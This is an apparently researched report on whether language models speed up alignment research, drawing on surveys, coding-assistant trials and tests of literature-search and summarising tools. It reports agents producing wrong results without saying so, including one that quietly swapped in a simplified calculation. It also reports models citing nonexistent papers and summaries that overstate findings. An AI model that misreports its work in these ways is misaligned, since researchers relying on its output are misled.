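# Do current language models speed up alignment research? The evidence on brainstorming, summarising, autocomplete and coding assistance

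## What the question asks and where it came from

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and to check that they do. Some alignment researchers have used language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more text, including computer code) in their work since at least 2022. At first the models mostly summarised papers and suggested ideas. By 2026 they were also writing and running whole experiments. Researchers disagree about how much this speeds up the work, and about whether the gain is large enough to affect the field's chances of solving alignment.

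### What alignment researchers do

Alignment research is a young field with no agreed subdivisions. In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) collected roughly three thousand articles and used a program to group them by the similarity of their titles and abstracts. They chose to use five groups, a number they acknowledge was partly subjective. Two groups are applied. One covers systems that act in an environment, and the other covers systems, such as language models, that turn an input into an output. Researchers in these groups tend to publish preprints. The other three groups (conceptual foundations, human values, and governance) are more theoretical, and researchers in them tend to post on the Alignment Forum, a curated website. Yearly output across both outlets grew from fewer than 20 articles in 2017 to more than 400 in 2022.

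An empirical project starts with reading and discussion, moves through a hypothesis, code and experiments, and ends with interpretation and a written paper. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) give a recent example in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. In alignment midtraining, developers train a model on documents about how it ought to behave before training it on examples of its tasks. They hope the model will apply the described values in situations that the examples do not cover. To test this, the team invented a world in which a model assigns crews to trading voyages. The model could be motivated either to obey a charter of fairness rules or to pick the cheapest crew. The team trained one model on documents about the charter, then on 8,192 worked examples in which both motives lead to the same choice. When the motives pointed to different crews, this model chose the charter's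 crew 90% of the time. When the team replaced 2% of the worked examples with ones that favoured the cheapest crew, the figure fell to 13%.

Someone then had to decide what the drop means, a judgement that faster coding cannot settle. Baines and colleagues conclude that public evidence does not show that midtraining solves the hard parts of alignment, but they allow that AI companies may have better versions of the method.

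In conceptual and mathematical work, by contrast, a researcher may try to define a vague notion such as "goal" or "agent" precisely enough to prove something about it, or may look for the flaw in someone else's proposal. The researcher works with notes, conversations and a whiteboard to produce an argument or a proof, and there is usually no experiment that would settle whether it is any good.

### Four kinds of help

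The crew experiment can illustrate each kind of assistance in the title. In brainstorming, a researcher asks a model for ideas or objections, such as reasons other than midtraining why the trained model might prefer the charter. Summarising includes finding the right papers as well as condensing them. A useful summary here would cover whether the effects of midtraining survive later training by reward, on which the earlier studies that Baines and colleagues cite have conflicting findings. Autocomplete proposes the next words or lines of code while a person types, such as the rest of a loop that loads each trained model and counts its choices. Coding assistance is broader, since the model writes, explains or repairs software on request. Baines and colleagues had Claude Fable 5, a model made by Anthropic, write the hundred small programs that present each crew problem as a memo, a letter, a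 table or some other kind of text.

Their paper ends with a statement on the use of AI, which shows how many parts of an ordinary alignment project now involve such help. They used AI to find literature, which they then read themselves, and to develop ideas and run experiments under their supervision. They also used it to draft sections of the paper, mostly appendices, and to generate the training documents. The statement includes no estimate of the time saved.

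In 2022 a researcher typically pasted text into a model's input box or accepted a suggested line. Use has since shifted towards coding agents, which are language models that write, run and correct code over many steps with little supervision. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, surveyed technical workers between February and April 2026. Respondents had used AI for programming for 19 months on average but agents for only 7, which puts the average respondent's first use of agents in the second half of 2025. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, has recently doubled about every month, according to Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use*, a running collection of data.

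Agents also make the four categories harder to separate. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents review the literature, propose methods, write the code and train the models in runs of up to 48 hours. Measuring autocomplete alone therefore covers a shrinking part of how researchers use these systems.

### The 2022 survey

The question of this report took shape in a small project at AI Safety Camp, a programme that helps junior researchers into the field. The project's team wanted to build tools on top of language models, and on 22 March 2022 it published a questionnaire to learn which ones alignment researchers would use. Its first proposals were a model that summarises existing alignment writing, another that expands a rough outline into a full forum post, and a brainstorming tool that generates counterexamples, counterarguments and new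 directions. The same group produced the map of the field. By June, Kirchner and colleagues had prototypes that summarised long articles and let readers search and compare them.

Timing was a large part of the motive. The team expected much stronger models within a few years and wanted interfaces and data ready beforehand, so that alignment researchers could use each new model heavily in the first six months after its release. OpenAI already had a more ambitious plan, to automate alignment research itself.

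jacquesthibs (2022) reported the answers on 19 December in *Results for a survey of tool use and workflows in alignment research*. jacquesthibs is the forum handle of Jacques Thibodeau, one of the map's three lead authors. Only 22 people had replied, and about half of them used the Alignment Forum as their main outlet, so conceptual work is probably overrepresented in the answers compared with the field today. Thibodeau also used GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, to pick out the main points from the free-text answers, so the exact order of the themes may be unreliable.

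Respondents spent most of their time reading, discussing ideas, writing and brainstorming. The balance depended strongly on the kind of research:

- Conceptual researchers listed reading and commenting on the forum, writing notes, connecting other people's ideas, working on proofs, and simply thinking. One gave 45% of the time to writing and editing blog posts, much of which went on working the ideas out. Another spent 20% letting ideas surface.
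- Programmers and people in interpretability (the study of how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour) spent by far the most time on coding and debugging. One put it at 70–75% of the time spent on interpretability. Typical obstacles were getting training to run across several processors and getting reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, to work at all.

By the respondents' own account, the time they spent on an activity was a poor guide to its importance. One person who ran reinforcement learning experiments spent 50% of the time programming, 20% reading and 15% developing ideas, but thought the ideas probably had the highest impact. Another spent less than 2% of the time discussing ideas and found that the most valuable activity. Twenty-two people are too few to show that such answers are typical, but if they are, a tool can take over most of a researcher's hours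 without helping with the part that determines the result.

Respondents' reported frustrations closely matched the four kinds of help. They had too much to read and struggled to find relevant papers. Writing was slow, new ideas and well-posed problems were hard to come up with, and turning an idea into working code took too long. Some complaints fit none of the four. One respondent's biggest obstacle was not knowing whether an idea was good or worth sharing, and others lacked feedback or collaborators.

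Thibodeau's team then asked which tools would make respondents more productive if the tools worked. Many strongly agreed that comments on their drafts from an AI version of their favourite alignment researchers would help. This fits their most common answer about where insights come from, which was conversation with other people. They also saw value in summaries, and less in an imitation of the forum with posts written by a model.

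A few researchers doubted the whole idea. One feared that a writing assistant would produce more poorly thought-out writing and make good material harder to find. Another expected tools for working with large bodies of literature to help alignment less than they help neutral or harmful research, because alignment depends more on understanding the half-formed ideas of a few people. All of these opinions were about imagined tools, but they show where researchers felt held up in 2022, which helps somewhat in judging whether today's tools help with the right steps.

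### Three measures of speed-up

"Faster" can refer to a task, a person's output or a whole field, and the size of the gain can differ between them. Time speed-up is how many times longer a given task would take without the AI tool. Value gain is how many times more valuable a person's total output is with the tool than without it. Progress speed-up is how many times faster a research field reaches its results because of AI.

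METR illustrates the gap between speed and value with a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for her data, which would have taken far longer by hand but matters little to the project. The example is realistic, since Anthropic found that its alignment and safety staff use Claude to visualise their data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the dashboard takes 4 hours of a 40-hour week and would have taken 40 hours by hand. The time speed-up is 10 on the dashboard and 1.9 over the whole week, because the same work would have taken 76 hours without AI. But without AI she would never have built a dashboard and would have spent those 4 hours on experiments. If the dashboard is worth as much to the project as 5 hours of her usual work, her week is worth 41 ordinary hours instead of 40, and her value gain is 1.025. If the project's main result also has to wait for a three-week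 training run, it arrives no sooner, and the dashboard has added nothing to progress.

METR (2026), in a note on how people change their tasks when AI becomes available, uses the term "Cadillac task" for something a person does only because AI has made it easy. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, lists some from his workplace, including building a viewer for the dependencies between a project's tasks and redoing all of a project's statistics for a single sanity check.

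The size of a time speed-up depends on which tasks one counts. METR separates the tasks a person would do without AI (old tasks) from the tasks the person chooses once AI is available (new tasks). In the mathematical companion to the note, METR writes t for the hours that one unit of a task takes and x for the number of units a person does. With 0 for the situation before AI and 1 for the situation after, and with sums over all tasks:

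- speed-up on old tasks = Σ t₀x₀ / Σ t₁x₀
- speed-up on new tasks = Σ t₀x₁ / Σ t₁x₁

METR's worked example is a software engineer who splits an 8-hour day equally between documents and pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code). Each takes an hour, so the engineer finishes four of each. AI then halves the time for a pull request, and the engineer finishes four documents and eight pull requests. The original eight tasks would now take 6 hours instead of 8, a speed-up of 1.33. The new set of twelve tasks takes 8 hours with AI and would have taken 12 without it, a speed-up of 1.5. The gain in value lies between these two figures. If value is the square root of documents times pull requests, it rises from 4 to about 5.66, a gain of 1.41. In a second version, a pull request takes 5 hours without AI and 1 hour with it, and the figures differ much more.

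| Effect of AI on pull requests | Speed-up on old tasks | Value gain | Speed-up on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as fast | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.50 |
| Five times as fast | 1.67 | 2.24 | 3.00 |

The ordering holds only if people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time to produce the most value. METR acknowledges that people act on the savings they perceive, which may differ from the real ones, and that the order can then reverse. Agents make the choice of tasks matter more. In February, METR (2026) reported that developers in its latest trial were attempting different kinds of tasks because they had agents, so time differences in the trial might not reflect differences in value.

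These definitions need care when applied to alignment, because METR built them around software work, where one can at least count pull requests. A researcher who cannot tell whether an idea is worth sharing can hardly estimate how much more valuable a month's ideas have become. Value gain is easiest to estimate for engineering in empirical alignment work and hardest for conceptual work.

Making individual researchers more productive may not speed up the field by the same amount. METR notes that even a correct figure for AI's value to individuals is only a proxy for overall progress, since AI may also change how organisations work or do research on its own. Experiments need computing power as well as labour, and Kwa guesses that researchers at an AI company would have to become about 3.5 times as productive before the company's overall pace of research doubled. His guess is about AI development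 in general, but empirical alignment projects also need computing power. Proofs do not, but other people still have to read them, understand them and check them for mistakes before anyone can build on them.

Two questions remain to be answered from the evidence. The first is how large the gain is for alignment researchers on each of the three measures. The second is whether that gain is marginal or decisive, meaning that it changes whether the field can solve its problem before far more capable systems arrive. The second answer depends partly on capabilities research, the work of making AI systems more able, because the same tools may also speed that up. The 2022 team saw this danger and planned to tailor its tools to alignment and keep most of the project private. The coding agents of 2026 are general products, and the people who build more capable systems also use them.

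## Randomised trials of coding assistance

Programmers choose which tasks to use AI on, so comparing tasks done with and without it mixes the effect of the tool with differences between the tasks. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning the tool to people or tasks at random. Researchers have run such trials on coding tools since at least 2022, first on autocomplete and later on chat assistants and agents. None of the trials described here measured alignment work. Most studied ordinary software development, though two from 2026 come closer to machine-learning research.

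### Autocomplete

Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) describe one of the earliest trials in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*. In May and June 2022 they hired 95 freelance programmers through an online marketplace and gave 45 of them, randomly chosen, the autocomplete tool GitHub Copilot. Everyone wrote the same program in JavaScript, a toy web server that reads a request for a page and returns either the page or an error code. The programmers could see the twelve tests their code had to pass, and they were paid more for finishing faster. Those who finished took 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 minutes without it, a speed-up of about 2.3 times. The reduction in time was 55.8%, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects that fits the data) of 21% to 89%.

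Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft or GitHub, the companies behind Copilot. The averages also leave out the 10 Copilot users and 15 others who did not complete both the task and the survey. The choice of task probably matters more. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) points out that a basic server is unlike most software work and that the model had probably seen many similar programs in training.

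Short, self-contained tasks favour the tool in other ways too. The instructions contain nearly everything the model needs, the programmer knows nothing about the project that the model doesn't, and the tests show immediately whether a suggestion works. In a large project, a programmer also has to find the right place for a change, follow unwritten conventions, and avoid breaking something elsewhere.

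Experiments inside large firms are closer to ordinary work. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, by Cui, Demirer and colleagues, combined trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company. Each firm gave a code-completion tool to a random subset of developers. Overall, developers with the tool completed 26% more tasks. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the plausible range is roughly 6% to 46%, and results varied between the firms. According to MIT Sloan, where Demirer works, the companies designed and ran the experiments and the researchers analysed the data. Less experienced developers were more likely to adopt the tool and gained more from it.

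Counting completed tasks measures something different from timing a given task. Becker and colleagues object to counting output such as pull requests because developers using AI may split the same work into smaller pieces, which raises the count even if they get no more done.

### METR's trial of early 2025

Becker and colleagues at METR ran a trial on real tasks that were fixed before randomisation, so nobody could split them up afterwards. Sixteen experienced developers each listed bugs to fix and features to add in large open-source projects, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on that task.

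The developers had contributed to these projects for five years on average, and the average project had 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour. On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor that has a chat window and an agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the strongest models at the time. Another developer usually reviewed each finished change, and participants counted the time they spent on corrections as part of the task.

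The trial estimated the percentage change in completion time:

S = (expected time with AI allowed ÷ expected time with AI disallowed) − 1

In METR's trial of 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, developers took an estimated 19% longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts, and the 19% estimate corrects for this.

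Almost everyone had expected the opposite. Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result.

| Estimate | Change in time per task | Time speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 1.64 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 1.61 |
| Developers' forecast before each task | −24% | 1.32 |
| Developers' belief after the trial | −20% | 1.25 |
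| Measured effect | +19% | 0.84 |

The developers' forecasts for single tasks correlated fairly well with how long the tasks took (0.64 with AI, 0.59 without), so they could tell long tasks from short ones. But they misjudged the effect of AI, and dozens of hours of using it barely changed their minds. Peng's programmers erred in the other direction, guessing that Copilot made them 35% more productive when the measured time saving was 55.8%. So no standard correction would turn a person's own estimate into a measured speed-up. This is a problem for alignment, where researchers' own estimates make up much of the evidence.

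To see how developers spent their time, the team labelled 143 hours of screen recordings in segments of about ten seconds. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, reviewing the output and doing nothing visible on the screen.

Becker and colleagues then examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown. They found evidence for five:

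- The developers were too optimistic about AI, and so may have used it where it did not help.
- They were highly familiar with the code. AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best, and they reported that their experience left it less to contribute.
- The projects were large and complex, and developers reported that AI did worse in such surroundings.
- The output was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, most of them reported making major changes to clean up AI code, and reviewing and cleaning took 9% of their time.
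- The model did not make use of unwritten knowledge about the project.

The paper reports evidence against six other explanations for the slowdown. The developers had mostly used the leading models of the time, and only 3 of 54 recordings showed someone using AI on a task randomly assigned to be done without it. Unfamiliar software did not explain the slowdown either, since developers who worked in similar editors with and without AI were still 24% slower with it. Ten more explanations remained open. For instance, some developers found work with AI less effortful, so they may have accepted a slower pace in exchange for easier work. The paper describes all of these findings as suggestive, because each comparison uses only part of a small dataset.

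The result also depends on which tasks the developers submitted. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, one participant recalls holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, as well as large, open-ended new projects, where AI might have helped more. Random assignment makes the comparison fair for the submitted tasks, but they were not a representative sample of the developers' work.

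### The follow-up and its missing data

METR started a second trial in August 2025, by which time many developers had begun to use coding agents. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) covers data from 57 developers, 143 projects and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers had taken part in the first trial. The other 47 came from a wider range of projects, some smaller and newer.

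AI changed the time per task by −18% for the returning developers (interval −38% to +9%) and by −4% for the new developers (interval −15% to +9%). These are time speed-ups of about 1.22 and 1.04. Both intervals include zero, so the data alone do not rule out that AI made no difference.

METR nevertheless considers the true effect larger than these figures, because the trial was losing the people and tasks that stood to gain most.

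The study first lost developers at recruitment, because participants had to do about half of their submitted tasks without AI and a growing share of developers refused. Those who expected the most from AI were the most likely to refuse, so the sample leaned towards people who expected less from it.

Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did join told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without. Withholding such tasks can make the measured speed-up much smaller. In a hypothetical case, a developer has nine tasks that take 2 hours each without AI and 1.9 hours with it, plus one that takes 20 hours without AI and 2 hours with it. All ten tasks would take 38 hours without AI and 19.1 hours with it, a time speed-up of about 2. If the developer withholds the tenth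 task, the totals are 18 hours and 17.1 hours, and the speed-up falls to about 1.05.

METR had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made both problems worse. Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If the abandoned tasks were mostly long ones, the average time without AI would be too low, and the study would underestimate how much time AI saves.

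Working with agents also made hours hard to record, because a developer can work on something unrelated while an agent runs. If an agent runs for an hour and the developer spends ten minutes on it, recording an hour hides most of the time saved, but recording ten minutes requires the developer to keep track of many short interruptions. METR regards the recorded times as unreliable for people who ran several agents at once.

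The quality of the result could differ as well, because some developers wrote more tests or documentation in one condition than in the other.

METR's argument that its figures are too low relies partly on developers' expectations, which the first trial had shown to be badly wrong on average. Developers could still be right about which tasks gain more than others. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, checked this with METR's data and estimated a speed-up of 6% over all tasks and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. For the developer who gained most, the estimate was 25%. These results support METR's claim that its figures are too low, but they give little idea of how much too low, because the tasks with the most extreme expected savings never entered the dataset.

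In its *February 2026 progress report*, METR concludes that more recent models speed developers up materially. That is a reasonable reading, but it is based as much on conversations with participants and the likely direction of the bias as on the measured times. METR calls the data very weak evidence for how much the speed-up has grown since early 2025.

METR has considered several ways to fix the design. It could pay more for shorter, more intensive experiments, give everyone the same task, or assign each person to work either entirely with AI or entirely without it. The last option would stop people from choosing tasks based on the random assignment, but it would probably drive away even more of those who dislike working without AI.

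### Trials with newer agents

Some trials published in 2026 tested older tools. Anthropic's January trial, for example, used an assistant built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. According to *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity*, an article on the trade news site PPC Land, developers solved short tasks with Trio, a code library new to them. Those with the assistant took 23 minutes and the others 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The assistant could produce complete solutions on request, but some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing queries.

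Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, tested a coding agent on work much closer to research. Five people each tried to reproduce one result from each of ten published papers by running the original code, five with the agent and five without, for a total of 50 attempts. The papers came from a set of 20, half of them award-winning machine learning papers and half from the social sciences. The agent was OpenAI's Codex CLI, running GPT-5.4. Without it, participants could search the web but could not use generative AI.

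Attempts without the agent took 2.11 times as long as attempts with it. The real ratio may well be higher, because all attempts stopped after three hours. Five of the 25 attempts without the agent reached that limit, and none of those with it did. In 19 of the 25 attempts with the agent, the agent completed the reproduction on its own after a person started it. Participants found it most useful for setting up the software environment and running the code, which are common chores in machine learning and make little use of a researcher's specialist knowledge.

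This design largely avoids the selection problems of METR's follow-up. Participants did not choose their papers during the trial, and they could not drop a paper when they were randomly assigned to work without the agent. But there were only five participants, all of whom had co-written the study and knew what it was meant to measure. Nadgir and colleagues also had no verified answers to check the reproductions against, so they could measure how quickly people reached a result but not how often it was correct.

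METR has since tried the fixed-task option in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November. Every participant worked on making the same fine-tuning script run faster. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new examples, and alignment researchers also do this kind of ordinary machine-learning engineering. METR randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, and gave each participant eight hours of active working time. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

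No one in the pilot had to work without AI, so there was less reason to refuse. But this also means that the 1.8 figure compares two models and can't be compared with the other figures as a time speed-up. The gain of either model over working by hand remains unknown. Multiplying 1.8 by the factor of two from Nadgir and colleagues would also be a mistake, because they used another model on other tasks. The pilot does suggest that results from early 2026 are already out of date for some work. However, the task was favourable in one respect, since a shorter running time is easy to measure and the model can try one change after another.

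Even with better designs, the trials measure different outcomes, which may be the time a task takes, the number of tasks completed or the hours needed to reach a certain score. Wittig and Mailach (2026) reviewed the wider literature on coding assistants in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* and counted 187 different markers of productivity or related outcomes, with a single study typically using about five. They conclude that the assistants can help, but that the evidence does not support a simple answer for every setting. An average over all the trials would therefore mean little for alignment, and asking which trials resemble alignment work is more useful.

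### How far the results carry over to alignment

Much of the code in empirical alignment research is new, small and disposable. In the crew experiment by Baines and colleagues, the hundred programs that turn each crew problem into a memo or a letter have no ten-year history and no strict outside reviewers, and nobody may run them again once the paper is finished. Most of the causes METR found for the slowdown in early 2025 are weak or absent in such code. Becker and colleagues, who ran the METR trial, note that their results are compatible with large gains on small new projects and in unfamiliar code. The trial by Nadgir and colleagues, in which people worked on strangers' research code with a 2026 agent, resembles this work more closely than METR's does.

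Some alignment researchers, however, may be in much the same position as METR's open-source developers. Changing a large AI company's training system, for example, may mean working in a big codebase with unwritten conventions. Newer models may handle such codebases better than those of early 2025 did, but the follow-up study was too flawed to show how much better.

Errors are a bigger concern, because in research they can go unnoticed. When a web server has a bug, a page usually fails to load and someone complains, but an experiment with a bug can still run smoothly and print a plausible number. Suppose a program in the crew experiment had swapped the labels of the charter's crew and the cheapest crew in some memos. The measured share of choices that followed the charter would be wrong, but nothing would crash. The researchers also couldn't check the number against the right answer, since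 they ran the experiment to find it.

Agents do make mistakes of this kind. Nadgir and colleagues also ran agents without human help on 39 reproduction tasks with known answers. The best agents solved nearly all of them. Of the 56 failures the team classified, 18 came from using the wrong metric or calculation. In one case, GPT-5.4 computed four scores and then reported the wrong one. In another, Opus 4.5 could not load a piece of software, so it used a simplified calculation that skipped a data preparation step and got the wrong value.

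The agents' confidence ratings did not help identify such errors. Across repeated runs with five OpenAI models, the agents solved 93% of tasks but reported an average confidence of 32%, and their ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

Such checks are harder for someone who does not understand the code. In the experiments in *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), people completed a programming task, some with a coding agent, then answered questions about their code and extended it without the agent. Using an agent made the first version more accurate but reduced people's understanding of it, and did not make the extensions more accurate. Novices with an agent submitted code as accurate as that of experts but understood it less well. Participants still preferred working with agents.

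AI-assisted code may be as easy for someone else to take over as code written without AI, at least in a conventional application. Borg (2025) had one group of participants add a feature to a web application, with or without an AI assistant, and then randomly assigned their solutions to new participants, who developed them further without AI. The new participants took about as long and produced work of about the same quality with both kinds of code. For a research experiment, how easily others can take over the code matters less than whether the person who draws the conclusion knows what the program did.

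The main gap in the evidence is how long these checks take. In the web-server trial, the twelve tests checked the code automatically. Nadgir and colleagues stopped timing without verifying the result. METR's early 2025 trial did include review by another developer, and AI slowed the work, but the older tools and mature projects may explain the slowdown just as well as the review does.

The agents of early 2026 probably halve, roughly, the time it takes to set up, run and adapt small alignment experiments, and newer models may save more. The speed-up is probably smaller for a whole experiment, including enough checking to trust a surprising result, but no trial has measured this. Conceptual researchers write little code, so these trials are useful to them mainly as evidence that people easily misjudge how AI affects their speed.

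## Tests of literature search and summarising

Conceptual alignment researchers spend much of their time reading, so a tool that finds and summarises papers might help them more than a coding agent does. Most tests of these tools come from medicine and computer science, and they measure accuracy far more often than speed. None of the tests described here involved alignment researchers or alignment questions.

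### How the tools work

A language model on its own answers from what it learned in training, and it can produce a plausible reference to a paper that does not exist. Literature tools therefore search a collection of papers first and have the model answer from the passages they find, a method called retrieval-augmented generation.

Elicit is one of the older tools. Its makers, Byun and Stuhlmüller of the non-profit laboratory Ought, describe an early version built on GPT-3. It searched Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, by meaning, so it could find papers that used different words from the question. For each paper, it answered the user's question in one sentence based on the abstract and extracted details such as who took part and what the study measured. Users could then pick promising papers, and Elicit would search the works those papers cited and the later works that cited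 them.

OpenScholar comes from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. Asai, He and colleagues (2024), in *OpenScholar*, explain how it answers a question:

1. It searches 45 million open-access papers, cut into passages of 250 words. A small model converts the question and every passage into lists of numbers that are close together when the meanings are similar, and the tool takes the 100 closest passages. A keyword search and a web search add more.
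2. A slower model reads the question together with each passage and scores how relevant the passage is. The ranking also takes citation counts into account and allows at most three passages per paper.
3. A language model writes an answer from the ten best passages, with references to them. It then writes up to three comments on its own draft, searches again if a comment points out something missing, and revises.
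4. The same model checks that each claim in need of a source has one, and inserts references where they are missing.

### Whether the references hold up

When Asai and colleagues had GPT-4o answer without search, 79% of the computer science papers and 95% of the biomedicine papers it cited did not exist. OpenScholar's own small model cited no nonexistent papers, largely because it is designed to cite passages that the tool has already found.

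A real paper may still fail to support the sentence that cites it. Asai and colleagues measured this with a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of claims with a supporting citation and the share of citations that support their claim. On 100 computer science questions, OpenScholar scored 48 with its small model and 40 with GPT-4o. Without the step that ranks passages before the model writes, these scores fell to 28 and 23, so much of the tool's reliability depends on choosing the right passages. The scores may be too low because they ignore citations in neighbouring sentences, but readers still can't safely assume that a reference supports the sentence it is attached to.

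Sixteen scientists also compared the tools' answers with 108 answers written by experts. They preferred OpenScholar's answer to the expert's 51% of the time when it used the small model and 70% when it used GPT-4o. They preferred the answer from GPT-4o without search 32% of the time. OpenScholar's answers were at least twice as long as the experts'. But when the team cut answers from the GPT-4o version to about the experts' length, scientists still preferred them or called a tie in 75% of cases, compared with 77% before, so length does not seem to explain the result.

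A bigger problem is that the scientists, who spent about five minutes on each comparison, may have paid more attention to the quality of the writing than to facts and citations, as Asai and colleagues acknowledge. Some of the scientists also remarked that the tool cited outdated or less representative papers.

Scientists evidently want such tools. *In a study, AI model OpenScholar synthesizes scientific research and cites sources* (2026), the University of Washington's announcement of the work's publication in *Nature*, reports that the public demo received far more queries than the team had expected. The team is now working on a successor, DR Tulu, that searches in several steps. However, the published tests used models from 2024, and their figures for invented papers come from a model without search, so they are weak evidence about current assistants that look papers up. Search does less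 to prevent a model from attributing a finding to the wrong paper. *A two-stage RAG-LLM pipeline for roadmapping neuroscience research in operational environments* lists this among the known risks, along with summaries that reflect the model's training more than the papers it retrieved.

### Whether the search finds enough

In *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, Lau and Golder (2025) repeated the searches of four published medical and public health reviews using Elicit's paid version in February and March 2025. They gave Elicit each review's research question, adjusted its screening criteria to match the original ones, and compared the papers it selected with those in the review.

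| | Elicit | Original searches |
|---|---|---|
| Share of relevant papers found (average) | 39.5% | 94.5% |
| Share of retrieved papers that were relevant (average) | 41.8% | 7.55% |
| Papers retrieved across the four reviews | 191 | 11,904 |

Elicit gave a short list with few irrelevant papers, but it missed most of the relevant ones. It also found 11 relevant papers that the original searches had missed. Both methods may have found a smaller share of the relevant papers than the table shows, because Lau and Golder could count only those that at least one method had found.

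Elicit's search missed 91 relevant papers, although 76 of them were in Semantic Scholar, the database it searches. It found another 34 but wrongly screened them out, one of them because it scored exactly 4.8 and the threshold was "greater than 4.8". For one review, 9 of the 30 papers it accepted were older than the stated cut-off year.

How much this matters depends on why someone is searching. An alignment researcher new to a topic may be happy with a dozen good papers. But for a researcher checking whether anyone has already tried an idea, a list that omits 60% of the relevant work is risky, because missing a single paper can mean spending months repeating an old experiment.

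### Whether summaries keep a finding's limits

Tools can also misreport the papers they do find. *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers* (Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues, 2025) compared Elicit with trained reviewers at extracting seven kinds of information from 20 medical trials. Elicit was wrong or differed from the reviewers in 4.3% of cases and left out something important in 45.7%. It did best on study design, giving more correct detail than the reviewers every time. For treatment effects, 19 of its 20 extractions were incomplete.

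*Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* reports better results on 30 articles, where 80 of 90 extractions contained all the relevant data. Results again varied by item. Elicit extracted complete data on study design from all 30 articles, but on the item specific to the review from only 22. Alignment researchers often need such specific details, for example the exact prompt or model version.

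The largest test here looked at whether summaries make findings sound more general than they are. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, collected 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles from ten models. They looked for three changes:

- The summary drops the quantities or the group studied, so that a result about certain patients becomes a statement about a treatment in general.
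- The past tense becomes the present, so that "did not result in" turns into "does not increase".
- A description becomes a recommendation.

Across all the abstracts, the odds of such a broad conclusion were twice as high in the summaries as in the originals. Peters and Chin-Yee also had three of the models summarise 100 full medical articles, and compared the results with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in this respect.

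Asking for accuracy made matters worse. When Peters and Chin-Yee told the models not to introduce any inaccuracies, the odds of a broad conclusion nearly doubled compared with a plain request. Results for the newer models on 100 medical abstracts show how much this varied:

| Text | Broad conclusions, plain request | Broad conclusions, accuracy request |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
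| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude because its summaries did not draw broad conclusions significantly more often than the original texts. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet drew them twice as often as the abstracts did, and the difference only narrowly missed statistical significance. Lowering the setting that controls randomness in a model's output helped more clearly, cutting the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

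These percentages are not error rates, because a change of tense counts as a broader conclusion even when it would mislead nobody, and Peters and Chin-Yee did not check whether the broader claims were true. Some changes were still serious. One trial found that two specific doses of a diabetes drug controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people, whereas LLaMA's summary called the drug effective and safe. All ten models are at least a year and a half old, so the figures do not describe current ones. But most of the newer models tested did worse than the older ones, which is a reason not to assume that the problem has gone away.

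### What a dropped qualifier can cost

This kind of summary is especially likely to mislead when it covers alignment findings, because they often depend on details of the set-up. In the crew experiment, for example, the model mostly stopped following the charter once the team changed a few of the worked examples, so a summary of the original result alone would be accurate but misleading.

In an invented example, a paper reports that a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity, detected 92% of the model's false answers "in this model, under this prompt". An AI tool summarises this as "probes detect when language models lie". Another team then tests whether a new training method makes a different model more honest. Relying on the summary, the team measures honesty with the same kind of probe. After two weeks of training, the probe detects half as many lies.

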